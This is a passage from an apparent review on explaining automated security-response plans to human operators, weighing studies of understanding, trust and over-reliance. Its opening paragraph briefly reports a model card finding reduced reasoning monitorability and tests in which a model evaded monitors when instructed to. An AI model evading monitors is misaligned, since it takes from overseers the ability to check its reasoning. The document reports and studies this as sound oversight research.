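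*Lie to Me* also separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect the important factors in a model's behaviour by reading its reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a September 2026 model card that reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. However, OpenAI notes that its evidence of the model evading monitors comes largely from tests that instructed it to do so.

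### What a planner can add to a learned system

An explicit planner can guarantee the figures in its explanation, and a tester can check the stated reason. A trained policy can provide a guarantee about the actions its rules forbid. The values it assigns to the remaining actions do affect its choice, even if nobody can split them into downtime and exposed records. A language model's reasons come with neither guarantee. Hammar and colleagues' mathematical results bound how often the planner acts on a useless suggestion, but they don't cover the text that accompanies the suggestion.

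Planning with simulations still improves a language model's choice of actions. When Hammar and colleagues removed the simulations from their 2025 planner, recovery took an average of 20.87 steps instead of 13.46. But the same language model suggests the actions and predicts their effects. If it has wrongly learned that a certain patch removes the attacker, it will suggest the patch and then predict that it works.

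The proof that this planner filters out useless actions makes the problem concrete. It requires

$$\delta > 2\,\eta\,\lVert J\rVert\,\big(\lVert \tilde J\rVert + 1\big),$$

where $\delta$ is the least time that a useful action saves, $\eta$ is the error in the model's predictions on a scale from 0 to 2, and $\lVert J\rVert$ and $\lVert\tilde J\rVert$ are the longest expected recovery times in reality and in the simulations. If both are 13 steps and a useful action saves at least one, $\eta$ has to be below 0.003. Few predictions about a live attack will be that accurate. Hammar and colleagues themselves found that hallucinations fell more slowly than the theory predicts as they added candidates, and concluded that their planner doesn't fully meet the conditions.

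Comparing predictions with the real network avoids this circularity. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) has the model predict which alerts will come next. If different alerts arrive, the system revises its theory of the attack and plans again. An operator could easily follow an explanation such as "I expected signs of data theft but saw signs of sabotage, so I changed the plan." *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) uses a digital twin, a virtual copy of the network, to ground both the reconstruction of the attack and the recovery plan. Either check can expose a false belief about the attack, but neither shows whether the model's stated reason led to its suggestion.

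An organisation could get a faithful reason for the choice itself by letting the language model suggest plans and having an explicit planner score them. In the invented case, the model might propose copying the server's disk before patching, as the operator did earlier. The planner would explain its decision using the figures it calculated, so the operator could accept or reject the trade-off without trusting the model's text.

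The drawback is that the planner needs a model of what each suggested action does. Hammar and colleagues turned to language models because accurate simulators are rare. They note that the simulation in the CAGE 2 challenge covers only around 20 attacker and defender actions, while a language model can suggest any action it can describe. If an action is outside the planner's model, its effects have to be estimated before the planner can score it. If the language model supplies those estimates, the explanation should identify it as their source.

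## Whether explanations improve an operator's understanding

A faithful explanation is of little use to an operator who can't act on it. To find out whether explanations work, researchers need a definition of understanding that they can test. Sukkerd and colleagues use a practical definition, in which people understand a planner's decision if they can tell whether the plan is the best available by their own priorities. By this definition, the hospital operator understands plan B if they notice that another plan would suit the hospital better.

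### What counts as understanding

Suppose the system has told the hospital operator how plan B compares with plan A. A researcher could test the operator's memory by asking how long plan A would keep the server offline, or test prediction by asking what the system will do in the next attack. The researcher could also ask how clear the explanation was, which measures whether the operator feels informed. An operator could do well on all three measures and still approve plan B by mistake.

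An operator can also judge a plan correctly without understanding the planner. Plan B scores 125 points and plan A scores 85 under the hospital's weights, so the operator can correctly reject B without knowing the planner's weights or being able to predict its next choice.

Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, distinguish comprehension, or "knowing that", from enabledness, which is knowing how to do or decide something. In one of their examples, a student comprehends a short program when they see that it prints the verses of a song, and is enabled when they can make it start from a different verse. For an operator, knowing that the planner counts a minute of downtime as 1 point is comprehension, and recognising a plan that is wrong for the hospital is enabledness. An operator who can veto plans needs enabledness most. But Buschmeier and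 colleagues think the two usually depend on each other, and an operator who spots a bad plan without understanding how the planner weights factors such as downtime will have trouble correcting the planner.

Feeling informed is the easiest of these to measure and probably the least reliable. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people to work out the best age at which to claim an American state pension. During ten practice problems, one group received explanations that reflected how the answer was calculated, another received empty explanations that added no information, and a third received none. Everyone then solved ten more problems without help. People found the empty explanations as satisfying as the useful ones, but those who had received useful ones made smaller errors in the test. (The comparison with the third group was less clear. People who had received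 useful explanations earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy than people who had received none, but their average error was not significantly smaller.)

Prediction may not show whether explanations will improve performance, although it looks like a better measure. It tests a person's mental model of the system, and *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) describes a chain in which a good mental model leads to appropriate trust and good performance. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found different results for prediction and for actual decisions. In one experiment, people predicted what a simulated AI would decide about the fat content of a plate of food. In another, they judged the fat content themselves, with the AI's advice. People preferred explanations that showed similar plates when they were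 predicting, but ones that listed ingredients when they were judging. Yet those who judged noticed the AI's mistakes better when they saw similar plates. A designer who relied on either group's preferences could have chosen the wrong explanation for one of the tasks.

Sukkerd and colleagues asked participants whether a plan was the best option, which is close to the decision an operator has to make. But their participants had an advantage over most operators because they had nothing else to attend to. Buçinca and colleagues point out that people busy with a realistic task may pay little attention to an explanation.

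### The experiment with the delivery robot

Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. Each person imagined sending a robot through a building to deliver a package.

The researchers gave each participant a "cost profile" that showed how much each harm mattered by pricing it in dollars per unit, such as $1 for every second of travel time. The participant then saw a map with the robot's proposed route, said whether it was the best available route under that profile, and rated their confidence in the answer from 0 to 4.

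The study used 16 cost profiles with three maps each, for a total of 48 questions. In half, the robot's route was the best one for the participant. In the other half, the robot had planned with different, randomly chosen priorities, and a better route existed. Participants knew that the robot's priorities might differ from theirs, but not whether they did.

Everyone saw the route and its expected travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. One group, chosen at random, also received the contrastive explanation, which described one to three alternative routes and why the robot had rejected them. The other group was the control.

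To check that participants understood the task, the researchers asked them to calculate the total cost of each proposed route, with a calculator if they liked, and added one question with an easy answer. Seven people failed these checks, which left 49 in the control group and 50 in the group with explanations. These participants gave 297 answers in total.

#### What 3.8 times the odds means

The odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times higher with explanations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.03 to 7.12. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so someone who is right three times out of four has odds of 3. Sukkerd and colleagues report the ratio correctly in their results, but write in their discussion that people with explanations were "3.8 times more likely to be correct". The probability can't have been 3.8 times higher on every plan, because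 the control group was right more than half the time on some of them.

The paper doesn't list the percentages of correct answers, but its statistical model makes it possible to estimate them. The model is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 0.75 + 1.34\,E - 1.01\,M,$$

where $p$ is the chance of a correct answer, $E$ is 1 if the participant received explanations and 0 otherwise, and $M$ is 1 if the plan was misaligned and 0 otherwise. The following figures are calculated from these published coefficients, for a participant of typical ability and a question of typical difficulty:

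| Robot's plan | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Best by the participant's priorities | 68% | 89% |
| Misaligned | 44% | 75% |

On misaligned plans, explanations made participants about 1.7 times as likely to answer correctly and multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8. Without explanations, a typical participant did no better on those plans than a coin toss.

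However, the size of the improvement is uncertain. If the control group's 44 per cent is taken as exact, the confidence interval for the odds corresponds to a range of 61 to 85 per cent with explanations. The model also assumes that explanations multiply the odds by the same amount for both kinds of plan. Sukkerd and colleagues checked this assumption and found no significant difference, but with about 75 answers in each of the table's four cells, they could easily have missed a moderate one.

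#### Confidence

Explanations raised confidence by 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 4, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.74. The control group's average was about 2.8. Confidence was nearly the same for aligned and misaligned plans, so people without explanations were about as confident on the misaligned plans, which they usually got wrong.

The researchers also combined correctness and confidence into one score from −4 to +4, counting the confidence rating as positive for a correct answer and negative for a wrong one. Explanations raised the score by 1.72 points, with an interval from 1.03 to 2.42. Based on the published coefficients, the average score on misaligned plans was about −0.2 without explanations and 1.5 with them.

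The combined score shouldn't count as separate evidence that people became better at knowing when they were right, because it rises whenever more answers are correct. Most of the 1.72 points would have appeared even if nobody's confidence had changed. Sukkerd and colleagues don't report confidence separately for right and wrong answers, so participants who still misjudged a plan after reading the explanation may have been more confident in their mistake than they would have been without it.

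#### Agreeing with the robot

In Garlan's 2021 talk, under the heading "Potential Overtrust When Unexplained", the team reported that participants without explanations tended to agree with the robot. Based on the coefficients, a typical participant without explanations would have accepted 68 per cent of the aligned plans and 56 per cent of the misaligned ones, and so hardly told them apart. With explanations, the figures would have been 89 and 25 per cent.

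Overtrust could cause this pattern, but so could the task itself. Finding one better route proves that the robot's route isn't the best, but confirming that it is the best requires ruling out every other route. Someone who looks for a better route and gives up without finding one will answer "yes" even if they don't trust the robot. Similarly, an operator without explanations could calculate plan B's total using the hospital's weights, but couldn't tell whether another plan has a lower total.

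### What the explanations contributed

The explanations made the task easier because they gave participants alternatives with the differences already worked out, while the control group had to find alternative routes on the map and estimate their costs. Much of the remaining task for the group with explanations was arithmetic with the cost profile. For example, once the hospital operator has the figures for plan A, they can calculate its total in a few seconds.

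Sukkerd and colleagues argue that people must understand the planner's reasoning about several objectives to answer correctly, but people may only need to know what else the planner could have done. The sentence about what was "not worth" the extra collisions may not have helped. Giving a third group the same alternatives in a plain table would have shown whether it did. An operator who wants to catch bad plans would benefit either way, but a table would be easier to build and quicker to read.

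The comparison with no explanation also doesn't show whether a contrastive explanation is better than a simpler one. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a paper on software agents that plan from beliefs, desires and intentions, cites a driving study by Omeiza and colleagues that tested this. People who received contrastive explanations from a self-driving car didn't understand it significantly better than people who received ordinary "why" explanations, but they were better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

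Some of the remaining mistakes may have come from the choice of alternatives, just as a hospital operator who sees only plan D as the alternative may wrongly approve plan B. Sukkerd and colleagues don't report how often the alternatives shown to participants included the best route for them.

Participants in the robot study also had the explanation in front of them when they answered, so the study can't show whether reading many explanations makes an operator any better at judging a new plan without one. In the pension study, Shymanski and colleagues took the explanations away before the test, so they measured what people had learned.

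### How far the result carries to security

SoS-VO presents the robot study as part of the work on human-in-the-loop security, but several features of the experiment affect whether its result would hold in security.

The participants were lay people, but each had completed more than 50,000 tasks on the website and passed a test on applying a cost profile. An experienced analyst might recognise a bad mitigation plan without help, in which case explanations would add less. An analyst might also skim an explanation that a paid participant read carefully.

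The participants could see the whole building on one map. An operator can't take in a large network and all its possible responses that way, so without explanations they would probably find it even harder to think of a better plan. This is a reason to expect explanations to help more in security. But the alternatives in an explanation would also be harder to picture than routes on a map.

The most important difference is probably that the participants received their priorities in dollars, which gave every question a correct answer. A real operator may feel strongly that patient records matter more than downtime and still have no idea how many minutes of downtime a thousand records are worth. Researchers could ask operators for their weights beforehand and check whether their judgements of plans agree with those weights. If a judgement didn't match the weights, it would be hard to tell whether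 the operator had misunderstood the plan or had given weights that didn't reflect what they cared about.

The experiment also had no attacker and gave people no reason to doubt the robot's figures, so it tested only whether they noticed wrong priorities. An operator also has to notice wrong predictions, such as a downtime estimate that doesn't account for a new standby server. An explanation that makes it easy to compare two plans may even distract the operator from checking whether the figures are right.

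Participants were also under no time pressure. SoS-VO says the team recorded how long they took to answer, but it doesn't give the times. If people with explanations took twice as long, the delay would hardly matter for a package, but it could matter a great deal while an intruder is copying a database.

Finally, half of the robot's plans were misaligned, and a planner that somebody has tuned for an organisation should do better than that. Suppose only one plan in ten is misaligned and operators judge plans as accurately as the typical participant did. With explanations, about 43 per cent of their objections would be justified, compared with 13 per cent without. Explanations would help a lot, but an operator who objected to a plan would still be wrong more often than right. (In practice, people might also object less often once they had learned that most plans were good.)

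### Later studies

There appears to be no published experiment on whether explanations of a planned response help security operators or control-room staff recognise a plan that conflicts with their own priorities. The nearest studies concern alerts, measure only opinions, or come from other fields.

The study closest in subject is *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026). In it, 57 people with some experience of AI reviewed 20 alerts from software that detects attacks on drones. One group saw only the software's verdicts, another had a dashboard of explanations, and the third could ask a chatbot about the same evidence. Accuracy was 62 per cent without explanations, 74 per cent with the dashboard and 71 per cent with the chatbot.

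These figures are weaker evidence of better understanding than they seem, because the software was right about 14 of the 20 alerts. Someone who accepted every verdict without reading anything would have scored 70 per cent, and the groups with explanations did only slightly better than that. In the robot study, half the plans were misaligned, so blind acceptance would have scored 50 per cent, which makes that study's result much stronger evidence of understanding. When Nguyen and colleagues asked participants to rate their own understanding, the chatbot group averaged 3.78 and the dashboard group 3.68, although the chatbot group's decisions were slightly less accurate. Because the task was to judge alerts, the study doesn't show whether anyone would have chosen a better response.

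Other studies test whether people understand plans, but outside security. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), participants played a commander who asked a robot for plans and explanations and rated the plans as optimal or suboptimal. The robot explained where its model of the situation differed from the participant's, so the disagreement was about facts rather than priorities. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested summaries of how a team of agents divides its work. Twenty people recruited through university mailing lists answered questions about how the agents coordinated their tasks. The results suggest that they did better with the new summaries than with side-by-side diagrams of each agent's behaviour. Participants did not have to decide whether the team was doing the right thing, so this is evidence only of comprehension.

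Fouilhé and colleagues came closer to measuring enabledness in a study of an everyday planning task. They paid their 131 online participants a bonus of up to £5, based on the quality of the best plan each person reached with the system's help. A similar measure would suit a security exercise, because the operator's final response is what matters there. But the researchers kept only people who had used the explanations at least once, and an operator under pressure may not open them at all.

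*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) reports the study most like an operator's job. Four experienced ship's officers sat in front of simulated ship's controls and watched videos of a vessel whose software proposed a manoeuvre to avoid a collision. The software, which also minimises a sum of costs, compared its proposal with the original course and one other manoeuvre, and the officer accepted or declined the proposal.

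The officers rated the explanations as useful for understanding the system's reasoning, but were less sure that the explanations gave them enough information to make a decision. Jose and colleagues suggest this was because the screen lacked instruments that officers normally use. The form of the explanation may also have contributed, because it mentions only the criterion on which the proposed manoeuvre improves most. In the invented case, such an explanation would report that plan A adds 50 minutes of downtime but omit the 8,000 records it would protect, so an operator couldn't judge the trade-off.

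The study had four participants and no control group, and it didn't score their decisions, so it can't show whether the explanations improved anyone's understanding. One result is still a useful warning for anyone planning a test in security. In an encounter with two oncoming vessels, three of the four officers declined the software's proposal because they wanted to contact the other ships and agree on a different manoeuvre, one that broke a rule of navigation. The software didn't consider such an agreement when it rated manoeuvres. A test that scored answers only by those ratings would have counted the three officers as wrong, even if their plan was better.

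## Trust, reliance and the difference between them

Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is acting on its advice, and people can have one without the other. The three ship's officers who declined the software's manoeuvre may still have trusted the software. An operator who distrusts a planner may approve its plan because nobody has time to think of a better one. Another may trust the planner but overrule it because they know that payroll runs that night and that the model doesn't include it.

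*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) separates measures of attitude from measures of behaviour. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. In *ContextBuddy* (2025), for example, people who had classified intrusion alerts with an AI's help rated statements such as "I am wary of the AI" and "The AI is dependable" from 1 to 7. Researchers measure reliance by recording what people do with the AI's advice.

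An organisation needs appropriate reliance, rather than high trust or heavy reliance for its own sake. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. A mitigation plan is right if it is the best one available, given the operator's priorities and the true state of the network.

### How trust can rise while decisions get worse

Suppose a planner proposes 100 plans, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. These invented figures compare an operator who sees only the plans with one who also reads fluent explanations:

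| | Plans only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right plans followed | 68 | 77 |
| Right plans rejected | 12 | 3 |
| Wrong plans followed | 4 | 16 |
| Wrong plans rejected | 16 | 4 |
| **Correct decisions** | **84** | **81** |

With explanations, the operator agrees with the planner 93 times instead of 72, and would probably rate it higher on a trust questionnaire. But the operator accepts 12 more wrong plans and only 9 more right ones, and so makes 3 fewer correct decisions overall.

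Whether more agreement helps depends on how often the planner is right. Let $p$ be the share of plans that are right, $\Delta_R$ the increase in the share of right plans the operator follows, and $\Delta_W$ the same increase for wrong plans. Correct decisions become more common only if

$$p\,\Delta_R > (1-p)\,\Delta_W.$$

In the table, the left side is 0.8 × 0.1125 = 0.09 and the right side is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If the planner had been right 90 times in 100, the same change in the operator's behaviour would have improved the decisions, because the left side would have been about 0.10 and the right side 0.06. Explanations can therefore look helpful in an experiment with an accurate system even if they only make people more inclined to agree with it. The formula also gives every mistake the same weight, although approving one disastrous plan may do more damage than rejecting a dozen good ones.

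### What security studies have found

*You Know Why, but Still Rely* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2026) studied 139 people making decisions about blocking malicious internet domains. Explanations of the AI's decisions did not raise trust, and users with security knowledge reported lower trust after working with them. The explanations did not increase perceived workload or improve performance. Participants' comments suggest that they applied their own criteria, and that seeing where the AI draws the line between safe and malicious may have made cases seem more ambiguous.

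Lower trust would have been a good result if it had helped people catch the AI's mistakes. Their performance should then have improved, unless they also rejected more of its good advice.

Analysts at work may not look at an explanation. *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) reports a pilot with eleven analysts in a working incident-response team. A classifier labelled files as malicious or benign, and a new tool showed a bar chart of the ten features that had most influenced the label. The researchers logged the analysts' activity for 36 days before introducing the tool and 43 days afterwards. Of 2,834 alerts, the analysts promoted 17 for deeper investigation. They opened the existing explanation in two of the nine cases before the tool was introduced, and the new one in two of the eight cases afterwards.

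The pilot by Nyre-Yu and colleagues could hardly have detected an improvement in the accuracy of decisions, though they conclude that the tool produced none. They recorded whether analysts agreed with the classifier, but not whether the analysts were right. The analysts agreed in 15 of the 16 cases where the classifier gave a definite label. Only one analyst answered the questionnaire about trust. There is better evidence that analysts ignored the tool, though they may have done so partly because it was in a fold-out menu in a separate program and some of them had missed the training.

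The researchers' explanation is that checking one detector's reasoning wasn't part of the analysts' job. They had to decide whether a file was a threat, and they could look at the file itself and several other tools. The people who maintained the classifier had more reason to question its output. The three who were interviewed all wanted to see how confident the classifier was, which the tool didn't show.

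#### Comparing styles of explanation

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways of explaining an AI's recommendation about an alert. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each classified 16 simulated alerts, four in each style, as real threats, harmless anomalies or false alarms. One style showed the AI's confidence, and another gave reasons in two or three sentences. A third described what would have changed the recommendation, and a hybrid showed confidence first and gave reasons on request.

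| Style | Correct | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) | Changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| What would change the advice | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

Trust and accuracy rose together in this study, as a designer would hope. But every participant received some kind of explanation, so the study can't show whether any explanation was better than none. The paper also doesn't report how often the AI was right. If it was right 82 per cent of the time, participants could have matched the best result by accepting every recommendation.

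The paper labels the trust column "trust calibration", but the column comes from a questionnaire. Trust is calibrated if it is higher when the AI deserves it, which a single average can't show. The paper also calls the hybrid's changed answers justified, but its definition counts every change, including one from right to wrong. Novices sometimes accepted written reasons uncritically, which may be the most useful observation. Each percentage in the second column is based on only 96 decisions. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the design advice as preliminary.

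#### The drone study and its figures

An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues with 57 people reviewing alerts about attacks on drones seems to offer direct evidence of over-reliance in security. Agreement with the AI rose from 74 per cent without explanations to 86 per cent with a dashboard and 89 per cent with a chatbot. Participants also became less likely to keep a correct first answer when the AI contradicted it.

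However, these figures match those of an earlier experiment on loan applications, *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), which the drone paper doesn't cite. Of the 35 means, standard deviations and test statistics in the drone paper's table of behaviour, 33 are identical to those for the corresponding groups in the loan study. The two exceptions are the average accuracies with the dashboard and the chatbot. The loan study had 306 participants in five groups.

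The test statistics also don't fit a study of 57 people. With 19 people in each group, the statistic for the share of correct first answers that people kept should be roughly 10, calculated from the means and standard deviations, but the table reports 38.26. The loan study's five larger groups give about 38. The cause may be innocent, such as a mistake in preparing the table, but until somebody explains it, the drone study shouldn't count as independent evidence. The accuracies of 62, 74 and 71 per cent in the previous section come from the same table and are equally doubtful.

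The loan study is worth knowing for its own results. Participants decided each of ten applications, saw the advice of an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time, and decided again:

| | Advice only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Final agreement with the AI | 74% | 85–89% |
| Kept a correct first answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 11–29% |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 63–67% |

The ranges cover a dashboard and three kinds of chatbot, and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. People using the most fluent chatbot, which ran on a language model, were the least likely to keep a correct answer and did worst on a test of which features influenced the AI's output. In further analysis, people who felt they understood the AI better, or trusted it more, tended to over-rely on it more.

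#### Early mistakes and confident wording

Trust also depends on when mistakes happen. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, had people work through a stream of simulated alerts with an AI tool of uneven quality. Participants who saw correct recommendations early often moved towards accepting them almost automatically, while those who saw misleading ones early kept checking and overruling the tool even after it improved. Participants were also more likely to accept a recommendation if its language was assertive rather than hedged, regardless of its quality.

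This description is plausible, but the evidence for it is hard to judge. The methods and results sections don't give the number of participants. According to the paper, everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how only some participants could have encountered errors early.

If wording does have this effect, it matters for the Carnegie Mellon template, because the words "not worth" sound equally certain whether the alternative scores 1 point worse or 100. Adding the difference in points would show the operator when the choice was close.

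### From judging alerts to judging plans

Most of this evidence is about detections, which an analyst can check against the facts. A mitigation plan also depends on priorities, and an analyst can't determine from the logs whether protecting 8,000 records is worth 50 minutes of downtime.

The closest evidence on recommended actions comes from a field study in a university's security operations centre. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) spent 14 months there and built a language-model assistant. For each alert, it gathers evidence from the centre's tools and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. It can only read data, so an analyst must decide whether to act on the recommendation. The researchers compared the drafts with the final reports six analysts filed on 108 alerts.

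The analysts used at least some of the draft's text in 91 per cent of cases. They agreed with its verdict in 67 per cent and kept its recommendation in 69 per cent. But the last figure includes 38 alerts that the assistant classified as harmless, which had no recommendation to reject. Of the 70 recommendations the assistant did make, analysts kept 36, about half. When they rejected one, they usually kept the investigation and deleted the proposed action.

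People can rely heavily on a system's evidence without relying on its judgement about what to do. Several of the disagreements between the analysts and the assistant came from local knowledge. The assistant was unsure about 15 alerts for a type of connection that can hide an attacker, and the analysts closed them as harmless because students at the university often set up such connections. Five other disagreements were about how much weight to give an internet address's clean reputation when its traffic showed a suspicious pattern, which the researchers regard as a matter of judgement.

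These percentages measure use, not how often the analysts were right, since nobody independently reinvestigated the alerts. Three analysts handled 100 of the 108, and they chose which alerts to give the assistant. Its recommendations also didn't come from a planner that weighed alternatives. Still, if analysts accept an assistant's evidence but reject half the actions it proposes, there is little reason to expect a convincing explanation of an alert to settle what to do about it.

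Some findings about alerts probably apply to plans. Operators are likely to ignore an explanation that sits in a separate program, whatever it explains, and confident wording could make a plan as persuasive as a verdict. The results on accuracy are less likely to apply. The Sandia chart listed features of a file, whereas a contrastive explanation gives the operator another plan to consider. The experts in the study by Roch and colleagues had their own criteria for a malicious domain, which could have been mistaken, but an operator's criteria for a plan are part of what makes the plan right. The operator is therefore right to lose trust in a planner with the wrong weights.

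Overruling a plan is also harder to do well than overruling a verdict. An analyst who correctly rejects the verdict "malicious" has nearly always found the right answer, but a hospital operator who rejects plan B still has to choose among the other three. Under the hospital's weights, C scores 330 points and B scores 125 (lower is better), so replacing B with C would be much worse than keeping B.

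Operators also get poorer feedback on plans. The University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* draws on interviews with security professionals and reports that confidence in AI rises after visible successes and falls after errors. But nobody sees what a rejected plan would have done. If the patch in plan B works three times in a row, plan B will look like a success even if isolating the server would have been better each time.

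### The argument from explanation to better defence

Many proposals for explainable security rely on the argument that explanations lead operators to trust the system, trust leads them to use it, and use leads to better defence. Nyre-Yu and colleagues started with a similar hypothesis, that analysts who understood the classifier would be more confident and perform better. After the pilot, they called the assumption behind the tool a false premise.

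Explanations increase trust in some settings. *Explain, Don't Just Warn!* (2025) tested warnings about phishing, in which a fraudulent page imitates a real one to steal passwords. Its 150 participants saw either generic warnings or warnings that pointed out what was suspicious. Those who saw the specific warnings trusted them more and were better at identifying phishing. In the loan study, explanations raised ratings of how understandable and predictable the AI was, but had no significant effect on ratings of its reliability or on general trust. In the study by Roch and colleagues, trust fell among users with security knowledge. The phishing explanations helped people with little security knowledge most, so expertise may account for part of the difference in results, but the tasks also differed.

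Trust seems to encourage use. In the loan study, people who were generally inclined to trust technology relied on the AI more. But trust is only one reason to use a system. The analysts in the Sandia pilot used the classifier's labels while mostly ignoring its explanations. In the university centre, the assistant's first version presented correct results as text, and analysts used it on only three alerts in more than four weeks. Banstola and colleagues then had it attach screenshots of the pages where it found each result, and analysts used it on another 105 alerts over the next two months. The researchers think the analysts wanted evidence that they could check quickly and attach to a report. This interpretation is persuasive, although there was no control group and other things changed during that time.

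Accountability also affects reliance. Singh and Mulgund (2025) interviewed twelve security professionals for *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification with AI Under Infobesity* and found that decisions to overrule an AI depended partly on what people could defend under later scrutiny. An operator may therefore approve a plan they doubt because they have only a hunch to set against its recorded reasons.

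The claim that use leads to better defence has the least support. In the loan study, people followed the AI more but made about as many correct decisions as before. *LLMs in Cybersecurity* (2025) found that language models made routine security decisions more accurate and consistent, but also increased automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. Both effects can occur together because people who follow a good system more often make better decisions on average but also accept more of its mistakes.

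Greater agreement with an AI can be an improvement. The AI in the loan study was right 70 per cent of the time, so someone who always followed it would have beaten the average of every group. Following the planner more often is sensible for an operator whose judgement is usually worse. But an operator who always follows it adds nothing, and an organisation that employs operators to catch rare and serious mistakes needs their few refusals to be right.

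In *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 people who work in security operations and interviewed 24. Participants consistently said they would accept less accurate output from an AI as long as the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence, though they might behave differently during an attack. If they did what they said, explanations would increase trust in the AI and use of it while making the defence worse.

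*Unveiling the Hidden Layer* (Matschak, Ilja and colleagues, 2026) reports opposing effects of explanations in an experiment where 200 people classified prices with an AI's help. Explanations directly reduced what the paper calls negative consultations, roughly those that leave a person worse off after asking the AI. But they also raised trust in the AI's competence and shifted where people placed responsibility. The overall benefit of an explanation depends on which effect is larger, and that could easily differ between pricing and security.

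### Catching mistakes and answering for decisions

Explanations can improve decisions without raising trust, by making mistakes easier to spot. In the robot study, participants who received explanations accepted more of the good plans and fewer of the bad ones. The group that saw explained phishing warnings also recognised phishing better when there was no warning, which suggests that they had learned what to look for.

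The university centre provides a small example from real security work. The assistant reported that a computer's traffic matched a particular piece of malware. It had taken the malware's name from background material attached to the alert, and its own draft said that a search had found no matching activity on the machine. The analyst closed the alert as harmless. The draft contained the evidence against its own conclusion, so anyone who read it could catch the error. (How many errors the analysts missed is unknown.)

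For this to work, the explanation has to include something the operator can compare with what they already know, like the outdated downtime forecast in the standby server case. Nguyen and colleagues go further and suggest requiring operators to check a claim against the underlying data before confirming a countermeasure. This proposal doesn't depend on their disputed figures, but they haven't tested it.

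Explanations are also useful after an attack, even if nobody had time to read them during it. Suppose an operator approves plan B and the intruder takes 25 thousand records instead of the expected 10 thousand. If the system stored its explanation along with the weights and forecasts it used, investigators can tell whether the forecast was poor, the organisation gave too little weight to records, or the operator ignored a warning. Each of these problems has a different remedy, and investigators can't tell which one occurred from a log that records only "plan B approved".

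Rajhans also recommends recording which explanations an operator opened before acting, as evidence of due diligence. The record would help establish what information the operator had. But opening an explanation takes one click and doesn't prove that anyone read it, and operators who know someone will review their clicks may open every panel to protect themselves. It would be fairer to also record the operator's reason for approving or changing the plan, even in a few words. Investigators could then compare it with the system's reason, and a manager could see whether operators keep overruling the planner over the same weight.

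## When an explanation is worth the delay

An operator who reads an explanation before approving a plan gives the intruder more time. The Carnegie Mellon group therefore treats explaining as one of the actions a planner can choose, with its own benefits and drawbacks. *Explanations for Human-on-the-loop* (Li, Adepu and colleagues, 2020) describes an explanation by its content, effect and cost.

An explanation gives the operator information, such as the expected downtime of plan B. This changes what the operator knows and their ability to intervene. The explanation also causes a delay, and the operator may make a bad judgement. Even a faithful explanation can do harm if, for example, an operator reads that a good plan will expose 10,000 records, becomes alarmed and stops it.

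### A worked decision

In this invented example, a plan has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and a wrong plan loses 200 points unless the operator catches it. The operator catches 40 per cent of wrong plans without an explanation and 70 per cent with one. An explanation therefore saves an average of 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.4) × 200 = 6 points, so it is worth a delay that loses 5 points but not one that loses 10.

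Now suppose the explanation also adds a 2 per cent chance that the operator overturns a good plan, at a loss of 100 points. Nine plans in ten are good, so this costs 0.9 × 0.02 × 100 = 1.8 points on average. With a delay of 5 points, explaining now loses 0.8 points instead of gaining 1. In general, the value of explaining is

$$V = p\,(q_1 - q_0)\,L - (1-p)\,r\,M - D,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the plan is wrong, $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the operator's chances of catching a wrong plan without and with the explanation, and $L$ is the cost of a wrong plan. The added chance of overturning a good plan is $r$, the loss from doing so is $M$, and $D$ is the cost of the delay.

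Even an explanation that let the operator catch every wrong plan and never misled them would gain only 0.1 × 0.6 × 200 = 12 points. If the delay loses more than that, better wording can't make the explanation worthwhile. The formula also assumes that catching a wrong plan saves the full 200 points, but an operator who replaces it with another poor plan saves less.

The content matters too, because a shorter explanation costs less time but probably helps less. Suppose a one-line comparison raises the chance of catching a wrong plan to only 55 per cent, adds a 1 per cent chance of overturning a good one and costs 2 points in delay:

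| Chance that the plan is wrong | Value of the short explanation | Value of the full explanation | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.45 | −3.9 | No explanation |
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.8 | Short |
| 20% | 3.2 | 5.4 | Full |

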